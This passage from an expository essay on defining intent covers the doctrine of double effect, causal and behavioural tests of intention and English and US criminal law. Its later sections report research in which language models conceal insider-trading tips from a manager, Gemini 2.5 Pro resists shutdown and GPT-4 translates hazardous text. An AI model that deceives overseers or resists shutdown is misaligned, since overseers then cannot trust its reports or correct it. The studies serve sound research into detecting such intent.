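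Each of these agents in effect proposes a finer causal model that puts the harm on a side branch. In the bomber's version, the impact of the bombs causes both the deaths and the appearance of death, and only the appearance demoralises the enemy. This graph has the same shape as the loop model with three variables, so the deaths count as unintended.

Foot suggests that anything very close to what we literally aim at should count as part of our aim, which would merge the two variables, but she gives no test of closeness. Bennett doubts that there is one. FitzPatrick (2006) reports in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"* that Bennett at first concluded that the idea of intending something as a means was too messy for moral use. Bennett later called the bomber's excuse "outright crazy", but still rejected every substantial account of closeness he considered.

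FitzPatrick's first answer to the bomber is that the bomber has the causal order wrong. He has no special bombs that knock people out, so he makes the civilians look dead by killing them. The arrow then runs from death to appearance, and the deaths are intended even if death and appearance are separate variables. *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1994) points out a problem with this answer. If the bomber makes people look dead by killing them, then someone who stops an attacker with a flame-thrower may also do so by killing him, yet followers of Aquinas think that the defender can intend only to incapacitate. FitzPatrick also recognises that the bomber can reply that he makes people look dead by hitting them with bombs, and that their deaths are a further result.

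FitzPatrick therefore proposes that a harm is too close to an intended state of affairs to be a side effect if that state constitutes the harm instead of merely causing it. The dynamite causes the man in the cave to be blown to bits, and his being blown to bits constitutes his death. By contrast, turning a trolley merely causes the death of someone further down the track. This suggests that a causal model should use a single variable for two states if one constitutes the other.

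Several simpler criteria fail. Certainty is not enough, because the death of the man on the side track may be certain and still be a side effect. Logical entailment is also the wrong test, since a crushed skull does not logically entail death or even serious injury. On a common view of action, turning the trolley and killing the man are one act under two descriptions, so a test based on whether the agent performed one act or two would count ordinary side effects as intended.

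FitzPatrick also warns against relying on counterfactuals. The explorers would be delighted if the man survived, but this shows only that they do not want his death for its own sake. The causal definitions use a different counterfactual, in which the death is guaranteed instead of prevented. If the man's death and his removal from the exit are separate variables, this test also counts the death as unintended, because the explorers would still need to clear the exit if he were dead.

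The criterion seems to imply that the plane's owner intends to kill the passengers, although the case is a standard example of deaths that are foreseen and not intended. FitzPatrick argues that a bomber who obliterates a whole area to kill one militant cannot claim to aim only at the militant, because obliterating an area constitutes destroying everyone in it. Similarly, if the explosion of a full plane constitutes the passengers' deaths, the explosion and the deaths should share a variable, and the owner, who intends the explosion, would also intend the deaths. One could reply that the blast or the fall kills the passengers a moment after the explosion, but the same could be said of the militant's neighbours.

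Timing also raises a difficulty for the loop case. FitzPatrick contrasts the man in the cave, whose death is not a separate event from the explosion, with an attacker who dies of a knife wound perhaps a day later. The man on the loop is more like the man in the cave if he dies on impact, and more like the attacker if he dies in hospital. It would be strange if what the bystander intended depended on which of these deaths the bystander expected.

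Quinn tries to avoid the problem by asking whether the agent means to involve the victim in something that in fact harms him. In the loop case, the answer is yes in both models, because the bystander intends either the collision, which kills the man, or the death itself. Quinn's test gives this answer whether or not the collision and the death share a variable, as long as the model includes something that the bystander needs to happen to the man.

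But it is not always clear what that something is. Fischer and his co-authors discuss a case, attributed to David Lewis, in which enemy leaders see bombs explode over a city an instant before anyone below dies, and the sight alone demoralises them. Quinn replies that the bomber still involves the civilians by exploding bombs over them. Fischer and his co-authors then change the case so that the leaders see an optical illusion, which the plane produces on its final approach before the bombs drop automatically. The bomber's purpose no longer requires anything to happen to the civilians, so Quinn seems committed to treating this raid as easier to justify, though Fischer and his co-authors think it is just as bad.

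Quinn's test can also group too many cases with terror bombing. Jack wants to be alone with Mary, so he persuades Sam to drive to a coffeehouse, knowing that drunk drivers racing nearby will kill him. Jack needs Sam to leave, and leaving results in Sam's death, so by Quinn's test Jack is like Terror Bomber. Fischer and colleagues think his motives have the same structure as Strategic Bomber's, however wrong his act may be. Quinn could require the harm to come from the aspect of the victim's involvement that serves the agent's purpose. The test would then exclude Jack, who needs only Sam's absence, but arguably also Terror Bomber, who needs his victims only to appear dead. Deciding how tight the connection has to be raises the question of closeness again.

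### The student who wants good grades and a job

Splitting a variable can also add to what an agent intends. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss an example, suggested by Sander Beckers, of a student who will get good grades if she studies and a job if she gets good grades. She assigns a value of 10 to each and −1 to the effort of studying, so studying is worth 19 overall and not studying is worth 0. Either benefit alone would be enough to make her study, and it seems natural to say that she intends both.

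Under the 2018 definition, by contrast, the student does not intend to get the job. If the job were guaranteed, not studying would be worth 10, and she would still study. If the grades were guaranteed, the job would follow and not studying would be worth 20, so guaranteeing the grades is enough by itself to make her stop studying. The only larger set that would also be enough contains both the grades and the job, so it is not minimal.

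Whether she counts as intending to get the job also depends on how hard studying is. If the effort had a disutility of 12, studying would have a net utility of 8, and she would stop if only the job were guaranteed. She would then count as intending to get it. But a harder exam should not give her an extra reason to study for it, just as a higher risk of prison should not have given Louis an intention to kill.

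Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner solve this by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment she gets from good grades. We can then guarantee that feeling without the grades. But this helps only if the feeling is what she values.

| Held as studying would make it | Value of not studying (she values the grades themselves) | Value of not studying (she values the accomplishment) |
|---|---|---|
| The job | 10 | 10 |
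| The grades | 20 | 20 |
| The accomplishment | 0 | 10 |
| The accomplishment and the job | 10 | 20 |

If she values the accomplishment, she would stop studying if both it and the job were guaranteed, but not if only one of them were. She therefore intends the job. She still intends the grades, since guaranteeing them alone would be enough to make her stop. If she values the grades for their own sake, adding the new variable makes no difference, and the job remains unintended.

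The 2024 definition has the same problem. The story involves no uncertainty, so there is only one setting, and the numbers are the same. Studying is worth 19, while not studying is worth 10 if the job is guaranteed and 20 if the grades are guaranteed. Under this definition, then, the student does not intentionally cause herself to get the job.

The job can also count as intended without a sense of accomplishment, because Ward and colleagues treat utilities as variables and their definition does not exclude fixing them. Suppose the grades and the job each have their own utility variable. Guaranteeing both the job and the utility of the grades makes not studying worth 20, while guaranteeing either alone makes it worth only 10. The student then intends the job. If a single utility variable covers both benefits, guaranteeing that variable alone makes not studying worth 20, and the job again does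 not count as intended.

The two versions assign the same total utility to every outcome, so the student's preferences don't explain the difference. A sensible convention would be to give a separate utility variable to each thing an agent values for its own sake. This would settle the student's case, but not the loop case, where the question is whether to separate the hit from the death.

### Entailment and equivalence

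The logicians' problem of side-effects, described earlier, is a more general form of this difficulty. Intention is closed under entailment if anyone who intends one thing must also intend whatever it necessarily brings about. Closure under equivalence is a weaker requirement that applies only when neither can be true without the other.

In *Hyperintensional Intention*, Khaitovich and Özgün reject closure under both entailment and equivalence, whether the connection is logical or necessary in some other way. A familiar counterexample to closure under entailment is a patient who has a tooth filled, knowing that it will hurt, without intending the pain. Their counterexamples to closure under equivalence are less familiar. In one, a citizen pays her taxes to stay out of trouble, in a monarchy that always spends tax money on official ceremonies. She knows that her taxes are paid if and only if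 her paid taxes go towards ceremonies, but she need not intend to fund any ceremonies. In another, a customer asks a ticket clerk for train (2;13). The clerk knows that this train leaves from platform 2 at 13:00, but intends only to sell a ticket for the train with that number.

The causal definitions also violate both kinds of closure. In the loop model with three variables, the hit and the death happen together whatever the bystander does, but the bystander intends only the hit. If we merge two outcomes into one variable, however, no intervention can separate them, and an agent who intends one also intends the other. The choice of variables therefore determines which equivalent outcomes an agent must intend together.

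FitzPatrick's criterion is a restricted closure principle of this kind. If an agent knows that one state constitutes another, intending the first means intending the second. He makes an exception for connections that exist only by convention. For example, a teacher who gives a student an F may know that, under university rules, having an F makes the student ineligible for financial aid. The teacher can still intend only the grade and regard the loss of aid as the university's doing. The taxpayer could say the same about the monarch.

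Khaitovich and Özgün restrict closure using the agent's decision problem, which is the question the agent is trying to answer about what to do. Intending something commits an agent to intending its necessary consequences only if they help to answer that question. The clerk has to decide which ticket to take from a pile, and the departure time is irrelevant to that. An earlier theory by Bob Beddor and Simon Goldstein represents a decision problem as a division of possible worlds into groups, one for each complete answer. But the train's number picks out the same worlds as its time and platform, so this theory can't distinguish them. Khaitovich and Özgün instead treat decision problems as basic objects and let the modeller specify which propositions help to solve each one.

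This gives the right result for the clerk but doesn't settle the terror bomber's case, because someone still has to say whether he is trying to work out how to kill civilians or how to make them look dead. Khaitovich and Özgün explain the tax case by saying that the citizen controls whether she pays but cannot stop the monarch from spending the money as he does. The bomber can't stop his bombs from killing people either, so this explanation needs some further limit to avoid excusing him too.

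### Whose variables?

One response is to use the variables that the agent distinguishes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that the coarser loop model is appropriate for someone who cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him. Ward and colleagues also say that an observer's model must match the agent's own. This approach fits the case of Louis, who did not know that the pedestrian was his uncle.

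The problem with this view is that drawing a fine distinction can change what someone counts as intending. Suppose two terror bombers fly the same mission with the same bombs. One has never thought about the difference between killing people and making them look dead, while the other knows the distinction from reading Bennett. On this view, the first intends to kill the civilians and the second may not. *Plans and their Accomplishment* contains a similar case, in which a hired killer is told to shoot the first mammal he sees in a zoo. He shoots the zookeeper, then argues that he intended only to kill a mammal. His understanding of the difference between a mammal and a person does little to support that defence.

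An agent may be able to distinguish two outcomes without using the distinction in its plans. Sometimes its plans would show which outcome it was aiming at. Suppose the bomber learns that some of his victims are alive but unconscious, and that the enemy believes they are dead. If he only needed them to look dead, he has no reason to send another plane. But if he never considered this possibility and nothing like it ever happens, there may be no fact about whether he was aiming to kill them or only to make them look dead.

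The other response is to accept that intent is relative to a model. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call intention "very much model dependent", and think the same is true of causation and blame. The list of variables, like the reference set, can be stated as part of the question. This works less well when a court has to reach a single verdict, because the prosecution and the defence could each choose the model that suits them.

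A reasonable compromise is to separate two outcomes whenever one could happen without the other, even if the agent is sure that it won't. People can survive being hit by a trolley, so a model of the loop should have one variable for the hit and another for the death. In that model, the bystander intended the collision and knew it would be fatal. Whether this is as bad as intending the death is a moral question, and a modeler who merged the variables would be settling it by a choice of notation. But in the cave, one variable is enough, because it makes no sense to suppose that the man is in pieces but alive.

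Under this rule, the terror bomber can truthfully say that he did not intend the deaths if he wanted only the appearance of death. If Quinn is right, this does not help him much, since he still meant to drop bombs on people for his own purposes, and the bombs killed them.

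## Inferring intent from behaviour

The definitions of intent so far start from the agent's utilities and its model of the world, and an observer usually knows neither. But an observer can sometimes change the agent's circumstances and watch what it does. Suppose the insurer paid the plane's owner in advance, and he then went shopping instead of bombing the plane. That would be good evidence that he had planned the bombing for the money, even if we knew nothing else about his preferences.

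Ward and colleagues base a definition of behavioural intention on this idea. An agent behaviourally intends an outcome if guaranteeing the outcome makes the agent change its policy. As in their subjective definition, it may be necessary to guarantee several outcomes together, each in only some settings. Only the smallest combinations that are enough to change the policy count.

To make this precise, they represent the agent as a policy oracle, which is a map from interventions to policies. For every way of replacing equations in a model of the environment, the oracle gives the policy that the agent would then adopt. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the original model, $\Gamma$ the oracle and $\pi = \Gamma(\mathcal{M})$ the agent's actual policy. The agent behaviourally intends the outcomes of the variables $\mathbf{Y}$ in the chosen settings $W$ if

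$$\Gamma(\mathcal{M}_{\mathbf{Y}_{\pi|W}}) \neq \Gamma(\mathcal{M})$$

and no smaller choice of variables or settings would have the same effect. The left side is the agent's policy when each variable in $\mathbf{Y}$ is sure to take, in its chosen settings, the value it would have had under $\pi$.

This condition does not include utilities. The plane owner's oracle returns "bomb" for the original model and for the model with the deaths guaranteed, but "shop" if the payout or the explosion is guaranteed. An observer who saw these four responses could reach the earlier verdict without knowing what the owner values. The owner must know about the guarantee, though, because he will still bomb the plane if he hasn't heard that the money is already in his account.

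### When the test agrees with subjective intention

The behavioural definition attributes intent to anything that changes its behaviour under an intervention, which includes many systems. Ward and colleagues prove that it agrees with their subjective definition under two assumptions. The agent must be robustly optimal, meaning its policy maximises expected utility under every intervention. It must also break ties in a fixed way, choosing $\pi$ over an alternative only if $\pi$ is strictly better.

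The proof relies on the fact that if an agent keeps following $\pi$, guaranteeing an outcome that $\pi$ would have produced anyway makes no difference to the agent. For example, bombing is worth 50 to the owner whether or not the payout is guaranteed.

Suppose that guaranteeing some outcomes makes the agent switch from $\pi$ to $\hat{\pi}$. Because the agent is optimal in the changed model, $\hat{\pi}$ must be worth at least as much as $\pi$ in that model, and $\pi$ is worth the same in both models. This gives the inequality in the definition of subjective intention. Without robust optimality, the switch might be a mistake.

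Suppose instead that the inequality holds. If $\hat{\pi}$ is strictly better than $\pi$ in the changed model, an optimal agent has to abandon $\pi$. If the two are equally good, an optimal agent could keep $\pi$, so the proof needs the assumption about ties. Such a tie occurs for the recommender with the sleeping user if its only alternative to addictive content is always to show comedy. Guaranteeing the hour watched by users who are awake and prefer drama then makes the two policies equally good. A recommender that kept showing addictive content would still be optimal, and the test would fail to detect its intention.

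The proof covers the inequality but not the requirement that the sets be as small as possible, and the definitions can disagree about this requirement when the agent has several alternatives. The behavioural definition has no reference set, so the agent may switch to any available policy. By the behavioural test, Daniel, the philanthropist, therefore intends only the schools, although he also intends the clinics in comparison with doing nothing. To make that comparison, an observer would first have to withdraw the other program.

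The test can also give the wrong answer when the agent has mistaken beliefs. The owner might not know that his insurance has lapsed. To apply the test, we fix the payout at the value it would really have had, zero, and tell him. He then goes shopping instead of bombing the plane, so the test suggests that he intended not to be paid. The theorem does not cover this case, because bombing a plane for nothing is not optimal in the real world. Ward and colleagues cite a result by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that one can infer a correct causal model of the environment from a robustly optimal agent's behaviour. An agent that meets the theorem's optimality assumption therefore has no important false beliefs.

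### Coins, an ambulance and a banana

In 2024, Ward and colleagues applied the test to agents that other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles to collect a coin. The agent starts at the left end of the level, and during training the coin is at the right end, so the agent's behaviour does not show whether it is trying to get the coin or to reach the right end.

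Moving the coin helps show whether an agent intends to get it or to reach the end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of an agent trained on the normal levels, the agent still went on to the end, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it did not intend to get the coin. A second agent, trained with coins in many places, went for the coin wherever it was and no longer headed for the end, so it did intend to get the coin.

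The negative result is limited because guaranteeing one outcome shows only whether that outcome alone was a sufficient reason for the behaviour. If the first agent had wanted both the coin and the end of the level, it might have behaved the same way. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that a full test would have to check larger sets of outcomes, which they consider infeasible in practice.

The positive result depends on what counts as a change of policy. The second agent used the same trained network wherever the coin was. If it could see the coin, its route changed but its policy, strictly speaking, did not. A somewhat looser definition of policy change seems unavoidable when testing a system that has finished learning.

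Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, a language model from 2023, by changing its prompt. A user who feared they were having a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By the behavioural test, this change shows that GPT-4 had intended its first answer to get the user medical help.

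In another demonstration, GPT-4 had instructions to make the user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the user had already suggested a banana, it agreed. If the user suggested an apple, it kept hinting, so it was not reacting to just any mention of fruit. GPT-4 was then told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It first steered the user towards "monkey" and, once the user had said it, towards "banana". The test therefore counts getting the user to say "monkey" as intended too.

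### When the prompt changes more than the outcome

Ward and colleagues also give a counterexample. A user asked GPT-4 to translate a text containing hazardous instructions, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to do what the text described, GPT-4 refused. Since GPT-4 behaved differently when the user's knowledge was guaranteed, a naive application of the test implies that it had translated the text in order to teach the user something dangerous.

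Ward and colleagues offer two interpretations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was about until the user mentioned it, much as Louis did not recognise the pedestrian as his uncle. In that case it did not intend to pass on the dangerous knowledge. Alternatively, it may have recognised the text from the start, and the added sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. If so, they think it may have passed on the knowledge intentionally.

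On both interpretations, the added sentence was not a proper intervention because, besides fixing the user's knowledge, it changed either what the model recognised or its goals. One could test this by naming the subject of the text but having the user say that they do *not* know how to do it. If the model still refused, the mention of the subject would explain the refusal, and the guarantee would be irrelevant.

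The problem is likely to be common. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that changing the context easily changes a language model's beliefs, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tests how adding a single sentence affects a model's choice. The researchers interrupted a model while it was reasoning about its next move on a grid and added a sentence asserting that its second choice was correct. They analysed 201 cases in which the model would otherwise have made a different move from the one suggested. When the model gave that original move a probability below 70%, it always switched to the suggested one. Even when the probability was 95% or more, it switched 62.5% of the time. The added sentences recommended a move, so they probably had more influence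 than a plain statement of fact would. But the experiment shows that a changed answer alone is weak evidence about the reason for the original one.

Changing the instructions can still help to identify why a model behaved as it did. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examines a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had resisted being shut down. The resistance vanished when the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority, and the researchers attribute the original behaviour to a misguided attempt to finish the task. Like the coffee robot, the model could still have intended to stay on under the causal definitions, but only as a means of finishing the task.

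Chance can also change a model's answer. A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations and usually samples one at random. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) showed two models a factual record and asked yes-or-no questions about it. Where the sampling method did not rule out the false answer, about one in five sampled answers was false, even though the models usually gave the true answer a higher probability. A test of intent should therefore compare probabilities, or many sampled answers, before and after the change.

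It also needs a way to decide when two answers amount to the same action. Ward and colleagues simply looked for a difference in meaning. In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) develop a method for reasoning about a model's actions at the level of meaning.

Earlier methods worked with tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model produces one at a time. They represent each choice of token as a structural equation,

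$$X = \arg\max_v\,(\lambda_v + U_v),$$

where $\lambda_v$ is the model's score for token $v$ and $U_v$ is a random background term. If we see the model choose a token, we can infer that the background terms probably favoured it. Keeping those terms in a different context then makes the same token more likely there, whatever it now means.

Pona and colleagues illustrate the problem with a text adventure in which an agent meets a bear and picks option 2, hiding. We want to know what the agent would have done if it had met a lion in the jungle, where option 2 is to face it. The token-level method makes option 2 more likely, although the agent showed caution by hiding from the bear.

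They solve this by adding a variable for the meaning of the action, such as whether it is cautious or brave. From the agent's choice to hide, they infer the background term behind the meaning rather than the one behind the token. They use it to predict how cautious the agent would be with the lion, then work out which options fit that prediction, taking into account how likely the model was to choose each one. The method needs only samples of the model's output. In tests on a game, short biographies and Reddit comments, it preserved meaning better than the token-level method.

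The same approach could make tests of intent less sensitive to wording, since rephrased medical advice would not count as a new policy. But someone has to choose the categories. Categories that are too broad will hide real changes in policy, while overly narrow ones will treat trivial changes as new policies. So the result again depends on the choice of variables, in this case those that describe the agent's action.

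Another approach is to read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) does this for agents that operate computers. Its assessors check whether a harm was an "intended goal" in the agent's written reasoning or a mistake made while pursuing a harmless goal. This avoids altering the prompt, but it assumes that the written reasoning is what produced the action. A foreseen side effect also doesn't clearly fit either category.

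### Comparing an agent with the best and worst it could do

*Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) takes a different approach, meant for investigations after an accident. It models the situation as a Markov decision process. At each step, the agent observes the state of the world and chooses an action, and the state and action together determine the probability of each possible next state. Investigators need to know the agent's policy but not its goals.

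For any state, software can calculate three probabilities of reaching the event under investigation, such as a collision. $P_{\max}$ is the probability under the policy most likely to cause the event, $P_{\min}$ the probability under the policy least likely to cause it, and $P_\pi$ the probability under the agent's own policy. From these they define

$$\text{agency} = P_{\max} - P_{\min}, \qquad \text{intention quotient} = \frac{P_\pi - P_{\min}}{P_{\max} - P_{\min}}.$$

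Agency measures how much the agent's choices could affect whether an event happens. The intention quotient is 1 if the agent does as much as possible to bring the event about and 0 if it does as much as possible to avoid it.

For a sequence of states, the overall agency is the average of the agency in each state, and the overall quotient is the average of the quotients weighted by agency. Suppose that at one moment $P_{\max}$ is 0.9, $P_{\min}$ is 0.1 and $P_\pi$ is 0.7. The agency is 0.8 and the quotient is 0.75. A moment later, a collision is almost unavoidable, and the three values are 0.95, 0.85 and 0.86. The agency is now 0.1 and the quotient is 0.1. The average agency is 0.45, and the weighted quotient is (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.9 ≈ 0.68. The last-minute braking lowers the quotient only from 0.75 to 0.68 because it could do little to prevent the collision.

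In the main example used by Cano Córdoba and colleagues, a self-driving car hits a pedestrian at a crosswalk. The road was slippery, and a parked truck had blocked the car's view. The researchers gave a verdict only if average agency was at least 0.5. They then treated a quotient of 0.75 or more as evidence of intent, and one of 0.25 or less as evidence of its absence. To keep the comparison realistic, they excluded policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres.

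The car's quotient was 0.73, but its agency was only 0.18, because even a careful driver might have hit the pedestrian in those conditions. The method therefore generated similar scenarios, five at a time, varying how slippery the road was, how cautious the pedestrian was and whether the truck was there. With 21 scenarios, including the original, the quotient averaged 0.84 and the agency reached 0.50, enough to find intent.

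That finding was correct. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, explains that the researchers had programmed the car to drive to the end of the street and hit the pedestrian if it got the chance. They ran the same analysis on two other drivers:

| Driver | Scenarios | Agency | Intention quotient | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits the pedestrian if possible | 21 | 0.52 | 0.86 | Evidence of intent |
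| Ignores the pedestrian | 100 | 0.64 | 0.53 | Not enough evidence |
| Drives cautiously | 26 | 0.50 | 0.14 | Evidence of no intent |

The additional scenarios show how the car was disposed to drive, but not that its choices made much difference on the original occasion. There is therefore stronger evidence that the car was trying to hit the pedestrian than that it intentionally caused this collision.

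The quotient also has a more basic problem. It depends only on probabilities, so it cannot distinguish the plane owner's aim from a side effect when both are certain. If he bombs the plane, the quotient is 1 for both the payout and the deaths. The measure could distinguish them if he had another option, such as bombing the same plane while it was empty. If he took that option, the quotient would be 0 for the deaths and still 1 for the payout.

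The driver who ignores pedestrians gets a middling score for a similar reason. A driver trying to hit someone would wait until the pedestrian was vulnerable, and this driver doesn't. Cano Córdoba suggests that middling scores can represent negligence or recklessness. But he also says that agents can fall short of the best policy for a goal because of incomplete training or competing goals, so a middling score could also come from a driver who wants to hit the pedestrian but does it badly.

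The method also ignores beliefs. Cano Córdoba imagines a car that misreads "30" on speed limit signs as "80". It speeds up in slow zones, which the method counts as evidence of intentional speeding, although the car is trying to obey the limit. He argues that for other road users this systematic fault is functionally equivalent to intentional speeding. That may justify holding the manufacturer to a higher standard, but it does not show that the car was speeding on purpose.

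### Intent in definitions of deception

Definitions of deception often include intent, since a speaker can mislead someone by accident. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* illustrates the causal definition with a game. A signaller, who is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, chooses whether to defend or retreat. An opponent sees only this choice and decides whether to attack, which it wants to do only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gets 2 for not being attacked and 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. In equilibrium, the signaller always defends, and the opponent would attack only after a retreat.

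| Signaller's policy | Value if strong | Value if weak | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 3 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Defend if strong, retreat if weak | 3 | 1 | 2.8 |
| The same, with no attack guaranteed | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

If the signaller were sure not to be attacked, it would do better with the honest policy, so a weak signaller who defends intentionally causes the opponent to hold back. Belief is also defined by behaviour. The opponent counts as believing that the signaller is strong because it acts as if it had observed strength and would have attacked if it had observed weakness. When the signaller is weak, this belief is false and the signaller does not share it, so the signaller deceives the opponent. But an opponent who understands the game knows there is a 10% chance that the signaller is weak and holds back anyway. Taking a reasonable risk that turns out badly is not quite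 what people usually mean by being deceived.

Park and colleagues, whose account Shkolnikov discusses, define deception without requiring intent. They count a system as deceptive if it systematically causes false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, whether or not it has beliefs or goals. This definition is useful for classifying risks, but Shkolnikov wants a narrower one. He imagines a machine that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, it will trade and deny it, but it doesn't deny the trade in order to affect anyone. Shkolnikov therefore defines deceit as misrepresenting what the system knows, with the intent both to mislead the recipient and to achieve an objective.

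A consistent pattern of errors does not establish such an intent. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) gives models pairs of similarly difficult questions about chains of linked items, one complete and one with a missing link. It treats a consistent difference in performance between the two as a sign of a hidden objective, which it calls deceptive intention. Shkolnikov objects that the difference could come from ordinary limits on the models' abilities, and that nothing shows how misleading the user would benefit the models.

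His own experiments come closer to testing reasons. He had two models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, play a trading system that had used a secret tip about a merger and then had to say whether it had received non-public information. In one version, Amy, the manager reading the report, knew only what it said. In the other, she already knew about the tip, so a denial could not mislead her. This second version prevents the supposed aim instead of guaranteeing it, as in Ashton's version of the 2015 model.

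Gemma's preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher when Amy did not know, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. The possibility of misleading her therefore seems to have been part of the reason for concealment. But the effect depended heavily on how Shkolnikov phrased the question. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with positive phrasing, but only 8 and 1 with negative phrasing. Telling a model that Amy already knows may also cue it to be honest, much as mentioning the subject of the hazardous text may have cued GPT-4 to avoid harm.

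Shkolnikov also tested whether the models concealed the tip for profit. When concealment protected the gains, telling the models to maximise returns made concealment more likely, by 12 points for Gemma and 9 for Qwen under positive phrasing. If profit had been the reason, the same instruction should have made concealment less likely when concealing the tip would forfeit the gains, but concealment still rose, by 3 and 4 points respectively. Shkolnikov treats this comparison as exploratory because checks on whether the models had represented the payoffs properly fell below his standard.

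He also argues that none of these experiments shows that a deceptive objective belongs to the model itself, since it could have come from the prompt or from training data. Explicitly suggesting that the system hide its source raised concealment by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen, compared with giving only a goal and a motive. The origin of the objective matters for deciding who is responsible, but the causal definitions of intent do not depend on where an agent's goals came from. For example, the plane's owner intends the payout whether he has always been greedy or someone talked him into it.

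## Purpose, knowledge and oblique intent in law

Criminal courts also infer intent from what people do, and must then decide how much that intent matters. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for state criminal law, distinguishes four grades of fault. The table shows how each grade applies to a death.

| Grade | Attitude to the result | Example | Usual offence |
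|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Has the "conscious object" of causing it | Blows up a plane to kill a passenger | Murder |
| Knowledge | Is aware that it is practically certain | Blows up a plane for the insurance | Murder |
| Recklessness | Consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it | Carries passengers in a plane despite knowing that a wing is cracked | Manslaughter |
| Negligence | Should be aware of such a risk but is not | Misses a crack that any careful owner would have found | Negligent homicide |

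Under the Code, a higher grade satisfies a requirement for any lower one, and recklessness is enough when an offence names no grade. Knowledge differs from recklessness in how likely the person thinks the result is, and recklessness differs from negligence in whether the person is aware of the risk. Only the distinction between purpose and knowledge depends on the person's reasons, and under the Code's definition of murder, either is enough.

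### From Moloney to Woollin

English law has no such list. Murder requires an intention to kill or to cause really serious injury, and Parliament has left judges to work out what intention means. In *Hyam* (1974), a woman had set fire to a rival's house to frighten her, killing two children. The House of Lords upheld her murder conviction because she had foreseen that serious injury was highly probable.

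The Lords retreated from this position in *Moloney* (1985). A soldier had shot his stepfather dead when the two drunkenly raced to load their shotguns after a family party. Lord Bridge held that foresight is evidence of intention, not intention itself. He told trial judges to avoid defining intention where they could and "leave it to the jury's good sense". For harder cases, he suggested asking whether death was a "natural consequence" of the act. The Lords criticised that wording a year later, in *Hancock and Shankland*, because it did not tell juries to consider how probable the death had been.

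*Nedrick* (1986) supplied a replacement. The facts resembled those of *Hyam*. A man with a grudge against a woman had poured paraffin through her letterbox and lit it, and a child died. The Court of Appeal reduced his conviction to manslaughter. It held that a jury may not infer intention unless death or serious injury was a virtual certainty, barring some unforeseen intervention, and the defendant knew this.

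In *Woollin* (1998), a father lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son, who hit a hard surface and died. The trial judge told the jury that awareness of a "substantial risk" of serious injury was enough for murder. The House of Lords held that this blurred the line between intention and recklessness, and replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter. They approved the *Nedrick* test but changed "infer" to "find".

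A jury may find intention when both conditions hold, but the test does not require it to. In *Matthews and Alleyne* (2003), the Court of Appeal still treated foresight of a virtual certainty as evidence of intention rather than as its definition, but conceded that there was very little difference between the two.

The difference matters in the plane owner's case because, by stipulation, he did not bomb the plane in order to kill anyone. If his foresight were only evidence of such a purpose, a jury that accepted this would have to acquit him of murder. It can convict him only if knowing that a result is virtually certain counts as a way of intending it, which lawyers call oblique intent.

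Jeremy Bentham, who coined the term, used it more broadly. He imagined a hunter who shoots at a stag knowing he is just as likely to hit King William II, and called the killing of the king obliquely intentional. Today, knowingly taking an even chance of killing someone would normally count as recklessness.

### Where foresight can replace purpose

There are good reasons to punish the plane owner as severely as someone who wanted the passengers dead. Most offenders have some further aim, and Ashton points out that without oblique intent anyone accused of a crime could call it a side effect. The owner also knew that people would die and went ahead, so he valued their lives less than an insurance payout. The prosecution also has less to prove, because it need not show exactly what the defendant wanted. The law therefore gives the difference between means and side effects less weight than the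 doctrine of double effect does, at least in deciding what counts as murder.

Attempts are a partial exception. The Criminal Attempts Act 1981 requires an "intent to commit an offence", so someone who recklessly risks a death that never happens has not attempted murder. Intent to cause serious injury is not enough either, although it would have been for murder if the victim had died. But English courts have accepted foresight of a virtual certainty in attempted murder cases, and the Model Penal Code's attempt provision covers a person who acts in the belief that the result will follow. An owner who is sure that his bomb will work can therefore be guilty of attempted murder if it fails.

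Other offences depend more strictly on purpose. In *Steane* (1947), an English court quashed the conviction of a British actor who had broadcast for Nazi Germany after threats to his family. The offence required an "intent to assist the enemy", and the court held that the jury should have considered whether he acted only to save his wife and children, even though he must have known that the broadcasts would help Germany. On a causal definition, he did not intend to help Germany, because guaranteeing that help would not have made his family safer.

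### Spoofing

A spoofer places orders in a market to mislead other traders about supply or demand. For example, the spoofer makes a large offer to sell, which pushes the price down, then buys at the lower price and cancels the offer before anyone accepts it. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 prohibits bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Foresight of cancellation cannot replace intent in this rule, because many honest trading firms cancel most of their orders and know in advance that they will.

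In *United States v. Coscia* (2017), a federal appeals court upheld the first criminal conviction for spoofing. Michael Coscia had commissioned a program that cancelled its large orders after a fraction of a second, or as soon as anyone began to fill them. On one exchange, about 36% of his small orders were filled, compared with less than 0.1% of his large ones.

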